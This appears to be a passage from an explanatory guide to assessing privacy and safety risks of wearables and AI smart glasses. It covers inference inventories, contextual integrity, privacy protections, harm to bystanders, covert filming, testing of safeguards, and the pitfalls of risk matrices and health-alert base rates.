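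A task may need far less data than the sensor can supply, so an assessor who is told that the assistant needs the camera should always ask how much of the picture it needs. Using less of one kind of data can also mean using more of another. Gaze tracking lets the glasses leave most bystanders out of the picture, but Yang and colleagues warn that eye movements can reveal the wearer's intentions, interests and emotional state. With text recognition added, the glasses could also keep a record of everything the wearer reads.

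### Making an inventory of inferences

The assessor can add an inventory of inferences to the data-flow map. For each data stream, the inventory lists what someone could currently infer, who could infer it, how accurately, and from how much data. It should include anyone who can get both the data and a suitable model, whatever the privacy policy allows. For Meta's glasses, that includes Meta, because according to EFF, a digital rights group, none of the AI features work without sending data to the company.

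Here is a partial inventory for the invented product. The accuracy figures are from the studies above, and the limits are illustrative.

| Stream | Possible inference | Who could draw it | Accuracy and data needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm movement | Sex, smoking, some brain and psychiatric disorders | The maker, or anyone who copies the data | AUROC of 0.995 for sex from one day (Wang and colleagues) | Delete one minute after each pulse check |
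| Arm movement while walking | Identity | Anyone with a named recording | 28% correct among 100 people, from three minutes and on a later day (Koffman and colleagues) | Never export raw movement |
| Hourly steps and heart rate, if the maker adds a fitness feature | Pregnancy, infection | The maker and apps with permission | AUROC of 0.864 for pregnancy from one week of 27 measures (Erturk and colleagues) | Share only daily step totals, delete hourly figures after two days |
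| Spoken questions | Gender | The maker, the cloud company and reviewers | Up to 94.8% from a voice template (Khan and colleagues) | Turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text |
| Eye movement, if the maker adds a tracker | When the wearer reads | Software on the glasses | 82.3% from two seconds (Yang and colleagues) | Keep only "reading" or "not reading" |

In the accuracy column, a figure from a study is only a starting point, because the study may have used better sensors or different people. The assessor should look for results on people who weren't in the model's training data and on data from later days, and compare them with how accurately someone could guess from age and sex alone. The inventory also needs rows for combinations of data streams, since pregnancy was easier to detect from two kinds of data than from one.

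The limits are guesses until someone tests them. Daily step totals surely reveal less than hourly figures, but the Apple study doesn't show how much less. The maker could find out by training a model on volunteers' reduced data and checking what it can still predict. Each row also needs a date, because a better model can make it wrong.

### Deciding whether a flow is appropriate

An inventory shows which inferences are possible, but many of them are welcome. Most wearers, for example, would want their doctor to know about an irregular pulse. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the 2000s, offers a way to tell welcome inferences from unwelcome ones. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting the information comes from. The assessor describes the flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information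 and the terms on which it is shared. A change in any of these may make the flow inappropriate.

For example, a wearer might show a doctor a heart alert from their watch, which the doctor receives in confidence. If the same alert went to the bus company that employs the wearer, most people would object, even though only the recipient and the terms of sharing have changed. A list of sensitive data types would treat both disclosures alike.

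The theory is also useful for inferences if the assessor treats the inferred fact as a separate flow. Suppose a wearer shares step counts with a fitness app for a contest among friends, and the app uses them to detect pregnancies and sells the results to a shop. The flow of step counts looks fine, but the sale is a second flow with a new sender, recipient and type of information, and the wearer took no part in it.

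One weakness of the test is that new devices may not have settled norms, and the ones that develop may be bad. If every bus company monitored its drivers' hearts, the practice would be normal but still unfair. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the assessor must also consider whether a flow serves the interests of the people affected and the purpose of the setting. Reasonable people can disagree about that, so assessors should record their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

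### What makers promise

Privacy policies are supposed to show wearers which data flows a maker allows. Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) rated the policies of 17 makers on 24 criteria in *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The criteria cover transparency, purpose of collection, data minimisation, user control, third-party sharing, security and breach notification. Two reviewers scored each policy on every criterion as 1 (low risk), 2 (some concerns) or 3 (high risk), so totals could range from 24 to 72.

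Google had the best score, 33, and Xiaomi the worst, 60. Most makers did well on letting people register without an official identity document (94% low risk) and see their own data (71%). Most did badly on publishing reports of requests for data from governments and others (76% high risk) and on having a process for outsiders to report security flaws (65%). For 41% of makers, the default privacy settings were high risk. The average policy was 6,113 words long and would take about 26 minutes to read.

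The totals are useful for finding weak points but not for ranking products, because every criterion counts equally. Letting users register without an identity document counts as much as encrypting their data. None of the criteria deals directly with what a maker infers, although the one on disclosing all uses of data comes close, so a maker could score well while calculating the probability that each wearer is pregnant.

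The main limitation Doherty and colleagues acknowledge is that a company's practices may not match its policy. Apple was in the best group, but in 2025 it paid $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri recordings from accidental activations. In 2022, Google settled with 40 US states for $391.5 million over tracking people's location after they had switched off a location setting.

### What the protections leave possible

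If the raw signal stays on the device, the maker can't reanalyze years of recordings with a better model. But keeping the signal there doesn't limit what the model on the device infers. Software on the watch could estimate the probability of depression every night and upload only that estimate, and the maker could still truthfully say that no sensor data left the watch.

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The maker sends the current model to many devices. Each device improves it with its own data and sends back only the changes, which a server averages. This leaves no central store of recordings to steal. However, the changes can themselves reveal something about the data behind them, and the trained model can still make inferences about wearers. For example, a million watches could jointly train a model to detect pregnancy without their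 recordings ever leaving the devices.

Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person, usually by adding random noise. Its strength is a number called epsilon (ε). Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, a small ε means that any result is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone took part in a heart study. Seeing the results could raise the attacker's confidence to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1 and 73% if ε is 1, but that confidence could exceed 99.9% if ε is 8. Calling a product "differentially private" therefore means little unless the maker states ε. With continuous sensing, the privacy loss also accumulates.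 If a watch contributes data every day with an ε of 0.1 per day, the simplest way of adding up the losses gives an ε of 36.5 after a year, which is hardly any protection.

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) found that embeddings from models of heart traces can reveal whose data the developers used for training. With some models, an attacker could detect every participant in the smallest datasets at a false alarm rate of 1%. Differential privacy addresses this risk. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) applies it to the related problem of sharing health data, and proposes publishing artificial records with similar patterns instead of real people's records. But differential privacy protects people only from the effects of being in the database. A model trained with it can still predict that a new wearer is pregnant, because it learned the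 pattern from other people's data.

Other methods alter the signal before anyone shares it. *CLOAK* (2025) disguises motion data, and attackers who trained new models on the disguised data could guess a private attribute with only 54% to 57% accuracy, close to chance. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (2025) adds noise to eye-movement data, which makes people harder to identify but keeps the data useful for predicting where they will look. These methods are promising when the maker knows which inference to prevent, but hiding one attribute is no evidence that others are hidden.

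Removing an attribute can also damage the product. In Khan and colleagues' tests, one method cut the accuracy of guessing gender from a voice template from 86.1% to 52.1% and hardly affected speaker recognition. But when the researchers applied another method to a model that recognises people by their typing, its error rate rose from 12% to 45%, too high for unlocking a phone.

Protecting one sensor stream also isn't enough. *Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024) found that disguising gaze data did much less to prevent identification when head and hand movements from the same headset were left unaltered. If the maker of the invented glasses added an eye tracker and disguised its data, it would have to disguise the motion sensor's data too.

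## Assessing harm to people nearby and misuse by wearers

Deleting movement data or disguising eye movements protects the wearer, but not a stranger in front of the camera. An assessment built around a consenting user leaves that stranger out at almost every step, because the maker tests the glasses on customers, asks them for permission and learns about problems from their complaints. A bystander has no account with the maker and, without noticing the camera, wouldn't know there was anything to complain about.

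To include bystanders, the assessor can write down who they are, where they encounter the glasses, what they can notice and what they can refuse. Here are example answers for the invented glasses.

| Bystander | Place | What they can notice | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter in the opposite seat | Train | The recording light, if they look up and know what it means | They can turn away or change seats |
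| Friend of the wearer | Party at home | The glasses, though they may forget about the camera | They can ask the wearer to take the glasses off |
| Junior colleague | Meeting | The glasses, if the wearer has mentioned them | They can object in theory, but the wearer may be their boss |
| Child | Swimming pool | Very little | Nothing, unless an adult steps in |
| Patient | Hospital ward | Nothing while asleep or sedated | They can't leave and depend on the staff |
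| Former partner of the wearer | Street outside a new home | Nothing from far enough away | Nothing, if approaching the wearer is dangerous |

Makers will often find little to put in the last column. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner tells people that they can ask a wearer to stop filming, but that the filming is probably legal. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), written on behalf of the EU's data protection regulators, explains that the household exemption often puts private wearers outside data protection law. Someone who later finds the footage online has few options, according to the Dutch programme EenVandaag's *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026).

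### Where wearers and bystanders disagree

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China. Participants read six short scenarios, such as a wearer filming a trip with companions on a street or a workout among strangers in a gym, and answered on scales from 1 to 7. On average, wearers rated recording as more reasonable than unreasonable in every scenario, with scores from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym. Average concern about privacy was 5.07 among bystanders and 4.59 among wearers, both above the scale's midpoint of 4.

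Bystanders and wearers disagreed more about what a wearer should do. In the gym, bystanders' demand for control over sharing exceeded wearers' willingness to provide it by 1.04 points, and their demand for prior consent exceeded wearers' willingness to seek it by 0.81. But an assessor who looked only at obviously sensitive places would miss the largest difference in concern, which was at a private party among friends (0.79 points). They would also miss the shopping mall, where bystanders were most likely to say they would avoid the camera (80%).

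Depending on the scenario, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something about the recording. Between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop, but no more than 13% would complain to an authority. A maker that counts only formal complaints would greatly underestimate how many people object. In the meeting scenario, 35% would accept the recording passively, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere, perhaps because objecting at work is hard.

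Participants reacted to imagined scenes, and people may do less in a real gym than they say they would. The researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists, and more than 80% of participants had a degree. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses.

In a diary study, *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues (2024) followed 15 wearers of Ray-Ban Stories, an early version of Meta's glasses, in daily life for 14 days and then interviewed them. The wearers thought the recording light was ineffective and, in the researchers' words, felt "emotionally burdened" with protecting other people's privacy. They wanted a more conspicuous signal for bystanders, but also a less noticeable one so that they wouldn't attract attention.

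The nine diary-study participants who were new to the glasses reflected critically on them much more than the six existing users did. In the Chinese survey, too, wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, while bystanders' concern stayed high. Wearers may get used to the camera, in which case a safeguard that relies on their tact will weaken over time. But both studies compared different people rather than following the same people for years, so the people who worry least may instead be the ones who buy the glasses. The diary study also can't show what bystanders thought, and anyone planning to film people secretly is unlikely to have volunteered for it.

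Some people also want a camera because they distrust those around them. The sociologist Yann Bruna interviewed seven users and 15 non-users of smart glasses between March and August 2026 for *The connected gaze*, a report commissioned by the EDPB. Many of the reasons for filming were harmless. One user was frustrated that he had left his glasses at home before a walk on the beach, because a phone couldn't capture exactly what he saw. But Bruna (2026) also describes people who film to collect evidence for a possible dispute, and non-users who wish they had had such a camera in the past.

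This use is hard to classify as intended use or misuse. A recording could help someone prove that a neighbour is threatening them, but a person who records every conversation just in case treats all their neighbours as suspects. The interviews show that some users have this motive but not how common it is, especially since Bruna found most of the seven users interviewed in online groups about the glasses.

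### Children, patients and targets of stalking

Each of these groups needs its own entry in the assessment because its members may not be able to look up, understand the situation and walk away, as an average bystander can.

#### Children

Children depend on adults to notice cameras. In August 2026, witnesses told police that a man had filmed children at a spray pool in Boston with a phone and camera sunglasses, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026). Some said he had followed a family who had been changing their children behind towels. He pleaded not guilty to 69 further charges in September, and nobody has proved the allegations in court. In this account, his behaviour drew attention, and people might not have noticed him if he had sat quietly on a bench.

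The assessor should therefore ask what a parent across the pool could notice, rather than what the child could. Children may also wear the glasses. *What are smart glasses and what do I need to know?*, official advice from New Zealand's Classification Office, suggests that parents discuss when it is okay to record other people and whether the glasses suit their child's maturity. If the maker allows teenagers to use the product, the assessment should also cover their classmates.

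#### Patients

In the hospital scenario of the Chinese survey, bystanders' average concern was 5.26, and 11% would have complained to an authority. A picture taken in a cancer clinic's waiting room suggests that the people in it are ill. Hiding their faces doesn't help much if an acquaintance recognises a coat. The microphones may also pick up what a doctor says behind a curtain.

On the other hand, a patient may want to record the doctor's instructions to remember them. The assessor could treat this as a separate use, in which the doctor agrees and nobody else is in view. A hospital can also make and enforce rules for its wards, which train passengers can't do.

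#### Targets of stalking

Hiding a person's face does not protect them from a stalker, who already knows who they are. The stalker can still use the street sign behind them or the badge on their child's school uniform. A prompt that tells the wearer to respect others does not protect them either. A confrontation could put the target in danger.

The wearer can also be the victim. Someone might give a partner the glasses as a present, set up the account and keep the password. If pictures back up to that account, the giver can follow the partner's day. None of the safeguards for bystanders would stop this, because the glasses are working normally and the light is on. The maker of the invented glasses could show the wearer who else has access and let them remove that person. But suddenly losing access might provoke the abuser, so the maker should first consult organisations that support victims.

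### Covert filming and harassment

For deliberate misuse, the assessor can fill in one form per use, as in the doorbell example, and add a question about what the glasses make easier than a phone does. People can also film secretly with a phone, but others recognise the gesture of holding one up, and filming with glasses doesn't require that gesture.

Known cases suggest what belongs on the list. Freiberger's *The Age Of Extortion Via Smart Glasses Has Arrived*, which summarises a BBC investigation, describes a man wearing Meta's glasses who secretly filmed a woman in a London shopping centre. The video got 40,000 views online, and someone demanded that the woman pay to have it removed. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes a man who was fined after pleading guilty to voyeurism for using smart glasses to record sex without the woman's explicit consent. The barristers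 also mention a witness who was coached through smart glasses during a court case, a misuse that doesn't involve the camera.

Many of the targets are women. JURIST's *Invisible Panopticon* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that covert footage increasingly supplies a market in sexual images that women never agreed to. Eunews reports that the German organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban and several retailers in August, after documenting a growing number of image-based abuse cases. Neither source shows how many of these images came from smart glasses.

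The assessor can't estimate a rate from such cases, because they come to light only when somebody notices the filming or finds the video, and news outlets are more likely to report a case with glasses than the same case with a phone. But the cases are enough evidence to include a misuse in the assessment, and they show how the harm grows. In the London case, the filming was brief and could have gone unnoticed, but the upload exposed the woman to thousands of viewers and to extortion. The maker has little control over other companies' websites, but it can at least preserve any records it has and make it easy for a victim to report an owner.

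### Identifying strangers by face

In 2024, two Harvard students demonstrated a system that ran images from camera glasses through a face search engine and combined the results with public records, which could reveal a stranger's name and other personal details. *The dark side of smartglasses and public surveillance*, an expert comment from RMIT University in Australia, calls this a way to "dox" people, or expose their private information. Because the students combined existing products and services, a risk assessment of the glasses alone would have missed the danger.

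It is unclear how far makers will go in adding face recognition themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in July, in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, that Meta was strengthening its protection against covert recording while reportedly testing a "super-sensing" prototype. Earlier press reports used this name for glasses that keep their sensors on for hours and might recognise people. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have already asked for a common EU position on smart glasses and named face recognition as one of the risks, according to Soares (2026) in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*.

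An assessor should treat face recognition as a foreseeable update, since the hypothetical glasses already have the camera and cloud connection it needs. A maker that never offers the feature still has to decide whether other apps can access the live camera feed, and whether the assistant will help identify someone from a name badge or a team photo.

A limited version would recognise only friends who have agreed to it, which could be valuable to a blind wearer. But to find a friend in a crowd, the software has to measure every face in view, including those of people who never agreed. It can also mistake a stranger for a friend. Suppose a wearer registers 20 friends and passes 500 strangers a day, and the software wrongly matches one comparison in 100,000. That makes 10,000 comparisons a day and, on average, one false match every ten days. This creates a new risk for a blind wearer, who may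 trust the announcement and start talking to a stranger about something private.

### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard that works on a careless wearer, who would stop filming if the glasses made it awkward, may do nothing to stop someone who wants to film secretly and will spend an evening looking for a way. It is therefore useful to test safeguards against each kind of wearer separately.

#### Recording lights

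The Dutch Consumers' Association tested Meta's glasses in 2026 and could record video with a sticker over the recording light, even after Meta's update of 2 September, according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* (2026). Meta says the camera should stop working when the glasses detect tampering. The association also found that the uncovered light was hard to see in bright sunshine or from a distance, although the camera could take usable pictures from that distance. Its research shows that unnoticed filming is possible and fairly easy, but not how many owners do it or what share of bystanders would miss the light.

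New York Times reporter Brian Chen took 200 photos and videos in public with Meta's glasses, and nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him (Pixel Envy, *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*). Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since commenting on a stranger's glasses is rude. In a US survey by the review site Security.org, only 20% of adults were very confident they could recognise camera glasses (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). The survey measured confidence rather than ability, but people who don't recognise the glasses won't look for a light on them.

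In the Chinese survey, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered the light sufficient, even after the researchers had shown them where it was and what it meant. It would probably work less well for passers-by who had no such explanation. Sound was the most popular addition among bystanders (71.7%), and it would also alert blind people. But in the follow-up interviews, one user said a loud announcement during a photo would be awkward. A wearer who feels that way will look for a way to switch it off.

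#### Recording that starts with speech

If the glasses could record only after a spoken command, people nearby might at least hear it. Tests by Hamburg's data protection regulator suggest the trigger itself can work well. PPC Land reports that Meta's glasses responded to the wake phrase almost exclusively when the wearer said it. False activations were rare and came from similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis", and the glasses could usually detect the mistake and stop.

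Requiring a spoken command to start recording helps prevent accidental recording. But a determined wearer could still use the button if the glasses have one, or whisper the command in a noisy bar, where people nearby could easily miss it. Removing the button would make filming in a quiet changing room much harder, but it would also exclude wearers who can't speak clearly. Another approach is to cut the microphone's power so that software can't listen while it is off. Gao and colleagues review a design of this kind that its developers evaluated in studies with 12 and 150 people. It would protect conversations, but the camera could still record.

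#### Masking bystanders

Automatic masking hides people in a picture before anyone else sees it. BystandAR, one such system, uses the wearer's eye movements and the direction of speech to guess whom the wearer is interacting with, and hides everyone else. Gao and colleagues cite an evaluation with 16 people in which it protected 98.14% of bystanders and kept 96.27% of interaction partners visible, though it had trouble with rapid movement.

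That is impressive for a prototype. But the hypothetical glasses send ten million pictures a day. If each picture showed two bystanders and masking worked as well as in the evaluation, about 372,000 faces a day would still reach the servers unmasked. Masking would also be harder on a street with running children than in a test with 16 people. The glasses would need an eye tracker too, and its data can reveal a lot about the wearer.

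The bigger weakness is that BystandAR assumes the wearer looks only at people who are willing to be recorded. If a stalker looks at a victim, BystandAR could treat the victim as the interaction partner and hide everyone else on the street, leaving visible the person an assessor would want hidden.

*See Me If You Can* (2026), a study from the German security research centre CISPA, tried a stricter rule that masks everybody until they consent. In interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders, bystanders called this approach essential and wanted even stronger masking, while wearers found it visually limiting and wanted to enable it only in some situations. These are opinions about a proposed system, and they don't show whether strangers would bother to give consent.

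Masking also has to be switched on. Consumentenbond's *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's glasses did not make bystanders' faces unrecognisable when the wearer asked the assistant a question, although they were supposed to. The assessor should therefore inspect the pictures that leave the phone.

#### Apps that detect glasses

Some phone apps look for the Bluetooth signals of nearby camera glasses and warn the phone's owner. These apps can work without the glasses maker's cooperation, but the owner can't tell from the warning who is wearing the glasses or whether they are recording. If one pair in 50 is recording at a given moment (an illustrative figure), 49 out of 50 correct warnings are about glasses that aren't recording. A missing warning doesn't mean there are no glasses nearby, since the app may not detect every model. Hong (2026), in *People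 are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed*, notes that people have many ways to hide from the glasses and that not all work.

Even an unreliable warning might be worth having for someone with a stalker. But a warning app is unfair as a general safeguard, because bystanders must install it and keep watching it to avoid a risk that somebody else created. Children and sedated patients can't do this. Participants in *Mind the Gap* made similar objections to gestures, special clothing and other signals that bystanders would have to give. One user asked "I know, but can I stop it?" about warnings in general.

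#### Restrictions by place

Smart glasses could switch off their cameras automatically in sensitive places. In the second part of their study, Wang and colleagues asked ten researchers and designers and ten experienced users to rate 12 safeguards. Automatic shutdown by location got the highest scores for protecting privacy, 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and designers and 6.0 from the users. However, the participants rated descriptions and pictures rather than working products. Satellite positioning can't distinguish a changing room on one floor from a shop on another, and a camera that recognises changing rooms by sight has to capture images of the inside before it can shut off.

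Venues can also ban the glasses themselves. New York State banned them from its 1,240 courts from 20 July 2026, according to Bada's *Les lunettes intelligentes face à leurs premières interdictions dans le monde* (2026). *Consumentenbond wil verbod op camerabril Meta om privacyzorgen* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the Dutch concert hall TivoliVredenburg announced a ban after a man secretly filmed women near the toilets at a festival in Rotterdam. A ban can stop a determined wearer if someone checks every pair of glasses at the door, which is easier for a court than for a swimming pool. It also spares bystanders from having to object in person.

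### What restrictions cost blind and low-vision wearers

A ban on smart glasses can take away a blind person's ability to find a room or read a form. The glasses can also warn of hazards, and they leave both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. *Smart glasses*, by LINC, the French data protection regulator's research lab, mentions glasses by .lumen that guide wearers with several cameras and process the images locally. There are more such examples than measurements of how much safer or more independent the glasses make people, so the assessor should ask blind wearers to test the product and record what they could do without it.

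Restrictions by place affect these wearers most in unfamiliar buildings, where they need the most help. New York's court ban includes glasses with prescription lenses, so even a wearer who never uses the camera has to bring another pair. About a quarter of owners in the Security.org survey use the glasses to correct their vision, according to *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026). Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, warns wearers with prescription lenses that they may have to take the glasses off in some places.

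Automatic shutdown has a similar drawback. A blind wearer may need the assistant to find the right door or the sink in a public toilet, where other people most want the camera off. Masking faces is less of a problem because the assistant can still read a sign or describe a kerb, although it can't tell the wearer that a friend is smiling.

The maker could reduce the conflict by separating description from recording. In a sensitive place, the invented glasses might still answer "Where is the exit?" but process the picture on the phone, delete it immediately and block all saving and sharing. This would prevent the most harmful uses, such as posting a video from a changing room, while keeping most of the benefit. The AI model running on the phone would have to be good enough to guide someone safely, and the maker would have to test that with blind wearers before turning off cloud processing.

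Other people in the room would still see a camera pointing at them and couldn't verify that it saves nothing. One of the designs in *Mind the Gap* uses different colours for video, AI processing and live streaming, which would help only people who know what the colours mean. A venue could instead exempt blind visitors from its ban, but they would have to disclose a disability at the door. It could also offer a staff member as a guide, though a visitor may have bought the glasses to avoid needing one.

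## Estimating likelihood and severity for a device that is always on

By this stage the assessor has listed more harms to wearers and bystanders than the maker can deal with at once. Many assessors rank them with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity with a rating in each cell. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, calls matrices the most widespread risk management tool and notes that they encourage discussion. But a matrix can put risks in the wrong order, and its likelihood scale is hard to apply to a product that runs all day on a million people's wrists.

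### What a risk matrix gets wrong

This illustrative matrix measures severity in money, only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Chance per wearer per year | Loss under €100 | €100 to €10,000 | Over €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | Low | Low | Medium |

If one wearer in 500 loses €200 each year because the assistant orders the wrong thing, the average loss is €0.40 per wearer. If one in 2,000 loses €8,000 after someone copies a bank card from a picture, the average loss is €4, ten times as much. Yet the matrix rates the first risk as medium and the second as low.

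Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed such faults mathematically. Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, and can then be less useful than ranking at random. Wearables often have this pattern, with many false alerts and few strokes. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix from a US military standard that ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. Cox also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

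The matrix above is better than many because every high risk in it costs at least €10 per wearer per year and every low risk costs at most €10. But the medium cells have no such limits, so they can contain both a harm that costs almost nothing and one that would bankrupt the maker. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof about when a matrix's ranking can agree with the underlying numbers.

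### One risk, three likelihoods

A likelihood also needs a unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains on 40% of days like this one, or that it will rain for 40% of today, in which case you will almost certainly get wet.

Suppose seven million AI glasses, about as many as EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025, each make ten recordings a day, with five recognisable faces in each recording. That is 350 million face captures a day. Suppose also that one capture in a million leads to serious harm, such as a stalker finding someone.

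| Unit | Likelihood of serious harm |
|---|---|
| One capture of a face | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One wearer's glasses over a year | About 1 in 55 |
| All seven million pairs on one day | About 350 cases |

All three rows describe the same risk, but counting captures puts it in the matrix's bottom row, while counting wearers puts it in the middle row. A maker that wants a low rating can choose to count captures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* calls this kind of choice "risk hacking" and recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations.

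The estimate of 350 cases depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the glasses are unused and the rest each make two recordings a day with one face in each, there are seven cases a day. That is still more than 2,500 a year, even though most people would call the event extremely rare.

### Why a good test can give mostly wrong alerts

The assessor needs two accuracy figures for the watch. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disorder who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't get one. The example below uses illustrative figures of a million wearers, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

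| | 1% have an undetected rhythm disorder | 0.1% have one |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers with the disorder | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 9,000 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| False alerts | 9,900 | 9,990 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 8% |

The watch is equally accurate in both columns. Nearly everyone is healthy in both, so the number of false alerts hardly changes, while the number of true alerts falls by 90%. A maker that starts advertising its watch to students could therefore make its alerts much less reliable without changing the model.

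A feature with lower specificity can have a higher share of correct alerts if the condition it detects is more common among the people tested. In September 2025, the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared an Apple Watch feature that checks the optical pulse signal for signs of high blood pressure (hypertension). The FDA compared it with hospital software that detects a heart muscle disease. That software has a specificity of 99.1%, but if only 0.2% of people have the disease, 13.7% of its alerts are right. Apple's feature has a specificity of 92.3% and a sensitivity of 41.2%, but 70.9% of its alerts in the main study were right because 31.4% of the participants had hypertension.

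Apple (2025) recruited some people because they had risk factors, so its sample may not represent the public. Jordana Cohen and colleagues therefore applied the study's accuracy figures to a national health survey. They estimated that, among eligible US adults, 69.1% of alerts would be correct and 79.0% of people without an alert would not have hypertension, according to HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension*. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives the results by group.

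| Group | Chance of hypertension before using the feature | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |

Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both age groups reproduces the table's estimates for each. But Apple found that, after adjusting for other differences, sensitivity in people under 60 was 0.69 times that in older people. The lack of an alert is therefore probably even less informative for a young wearer than the table implies.

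#### What nobody has measured about rhythm alerts

There is more evidence on rhythm alerts, but it leaves a larger gap. The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, enrolled 419,297 people. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 0.52% of participants got an alert over a median of 117 days. The researchers then mailed out patches that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal, for up to a week. Of 450 people who returned usable patches, 34% had atrial fibrillation.

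In the same study, the result was much better when the ECG was checked at the moment of a new alert: among people wearing the patch, it showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a clean patch a fortnight later doesn't prove that the first alert was false. But both figures cover only people who had already received an alert, so neither helps to estimate how many cases the watch missed.

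*What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the Apple Watch probably missed many cases of atrial fibrillation. The software version in that study checked one minute of pulse data every two hours, and more often once it found something irregular. It raised an alert when five of six checks were irregular, which takes at least an hour and a quarter. Apple hasn't published the details of later versions. In a similar study with Fitbit devices, only 67.6% of people whose ECG patch recorded atrial fibrillation got an alert at the time. All of them had already had an alert before wearing the patch, so the figure for everyone else could be lower.

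An assessor may find higher sensitivity figures. *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 meta-analysis, puts the sensitivity of smartwatches at 94.8% overall, but at 65.6% for Fitbit. *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* cites 98.5% for the Apple Watch's ECG feature, based on internal tests. But the wearer starts that recording manually, so the figure doesn't show how well a background check works when it skips every minute in which the arm is moving.

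*Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs*, a 2026 review, notes that people aged 65 and over, the group most at risk, made up only 1.8% to 12.1% of participants in the three largest watch studies.

### How a small daily chance adds up

A watch that never stops gets many chances to be wrong about the same person. If the chance of a false alert on any day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in n days is

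1 − (1 − p)^n

If a healthy wearer has a 0.1% chance of a false alert each day, the chance of at least one over a year is 31%. Among a million healthy wearers, about 306,000 would get a false alert, even though the model is right about 99.9% of them on any given day.

Older people who check their hearts often can get false alerts at a similar rate. *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts* (Kakei, Senoo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,820 people in Japan aged 60 or over who were taking medicine for hypertension. For three months, they used a home blood pressure monitor that also records an ECG. The monitor alerted 1,700 of them at least once to possible atrial fibrillation, but cardiologists confirmed the disorder in only 220, so around 41% of the people without a confirmed disorder got a false alert. If everyone measured twice a day and the errors were independent,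 an error rate of just 0.3% per session would produce this.

#### Errors that return to the same people

Days are rarely independent, because the cause of a false alert often stays with the wearer. Someone may have harmless extra heartbeats or always wear the strap too loosely. Compare two illustrative ways of distributing the same number of errors among a million wearers:

| | Spread evenly | Concentrated in 5% of wearers |
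|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of a false alert | 0.1% for everyone | 2% for 50,000 people, zero for the rest |
| False alerts in a year | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| People with at least one | 306,000 | Almost 50,000 |
| Average per affected person | 1.2 | 7.3 |

Apple's hypertension alerts look more like the second column. In a separate two-year study with six 30-day periods, 13.6% of the 187 people without hypertension got at least one false alert, according to the FDA's summary. If errors were independent and specificity were 92.3%, as in the main study, about 38% would have got one (1 − 0.923^6). Despite the small sample, the 95% confidence interval of 7.5% to 19.8% is well below that. Most of the affected people got their first false alert in the first month.

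In the main study, 53 of the 99 people who got false alerts had elevated blood pressure just below the threshold for hypertension, although people in that range made up only 24% of the participants without hypertension. For them, a "false" alert may still be a useful reason to see a doctor.

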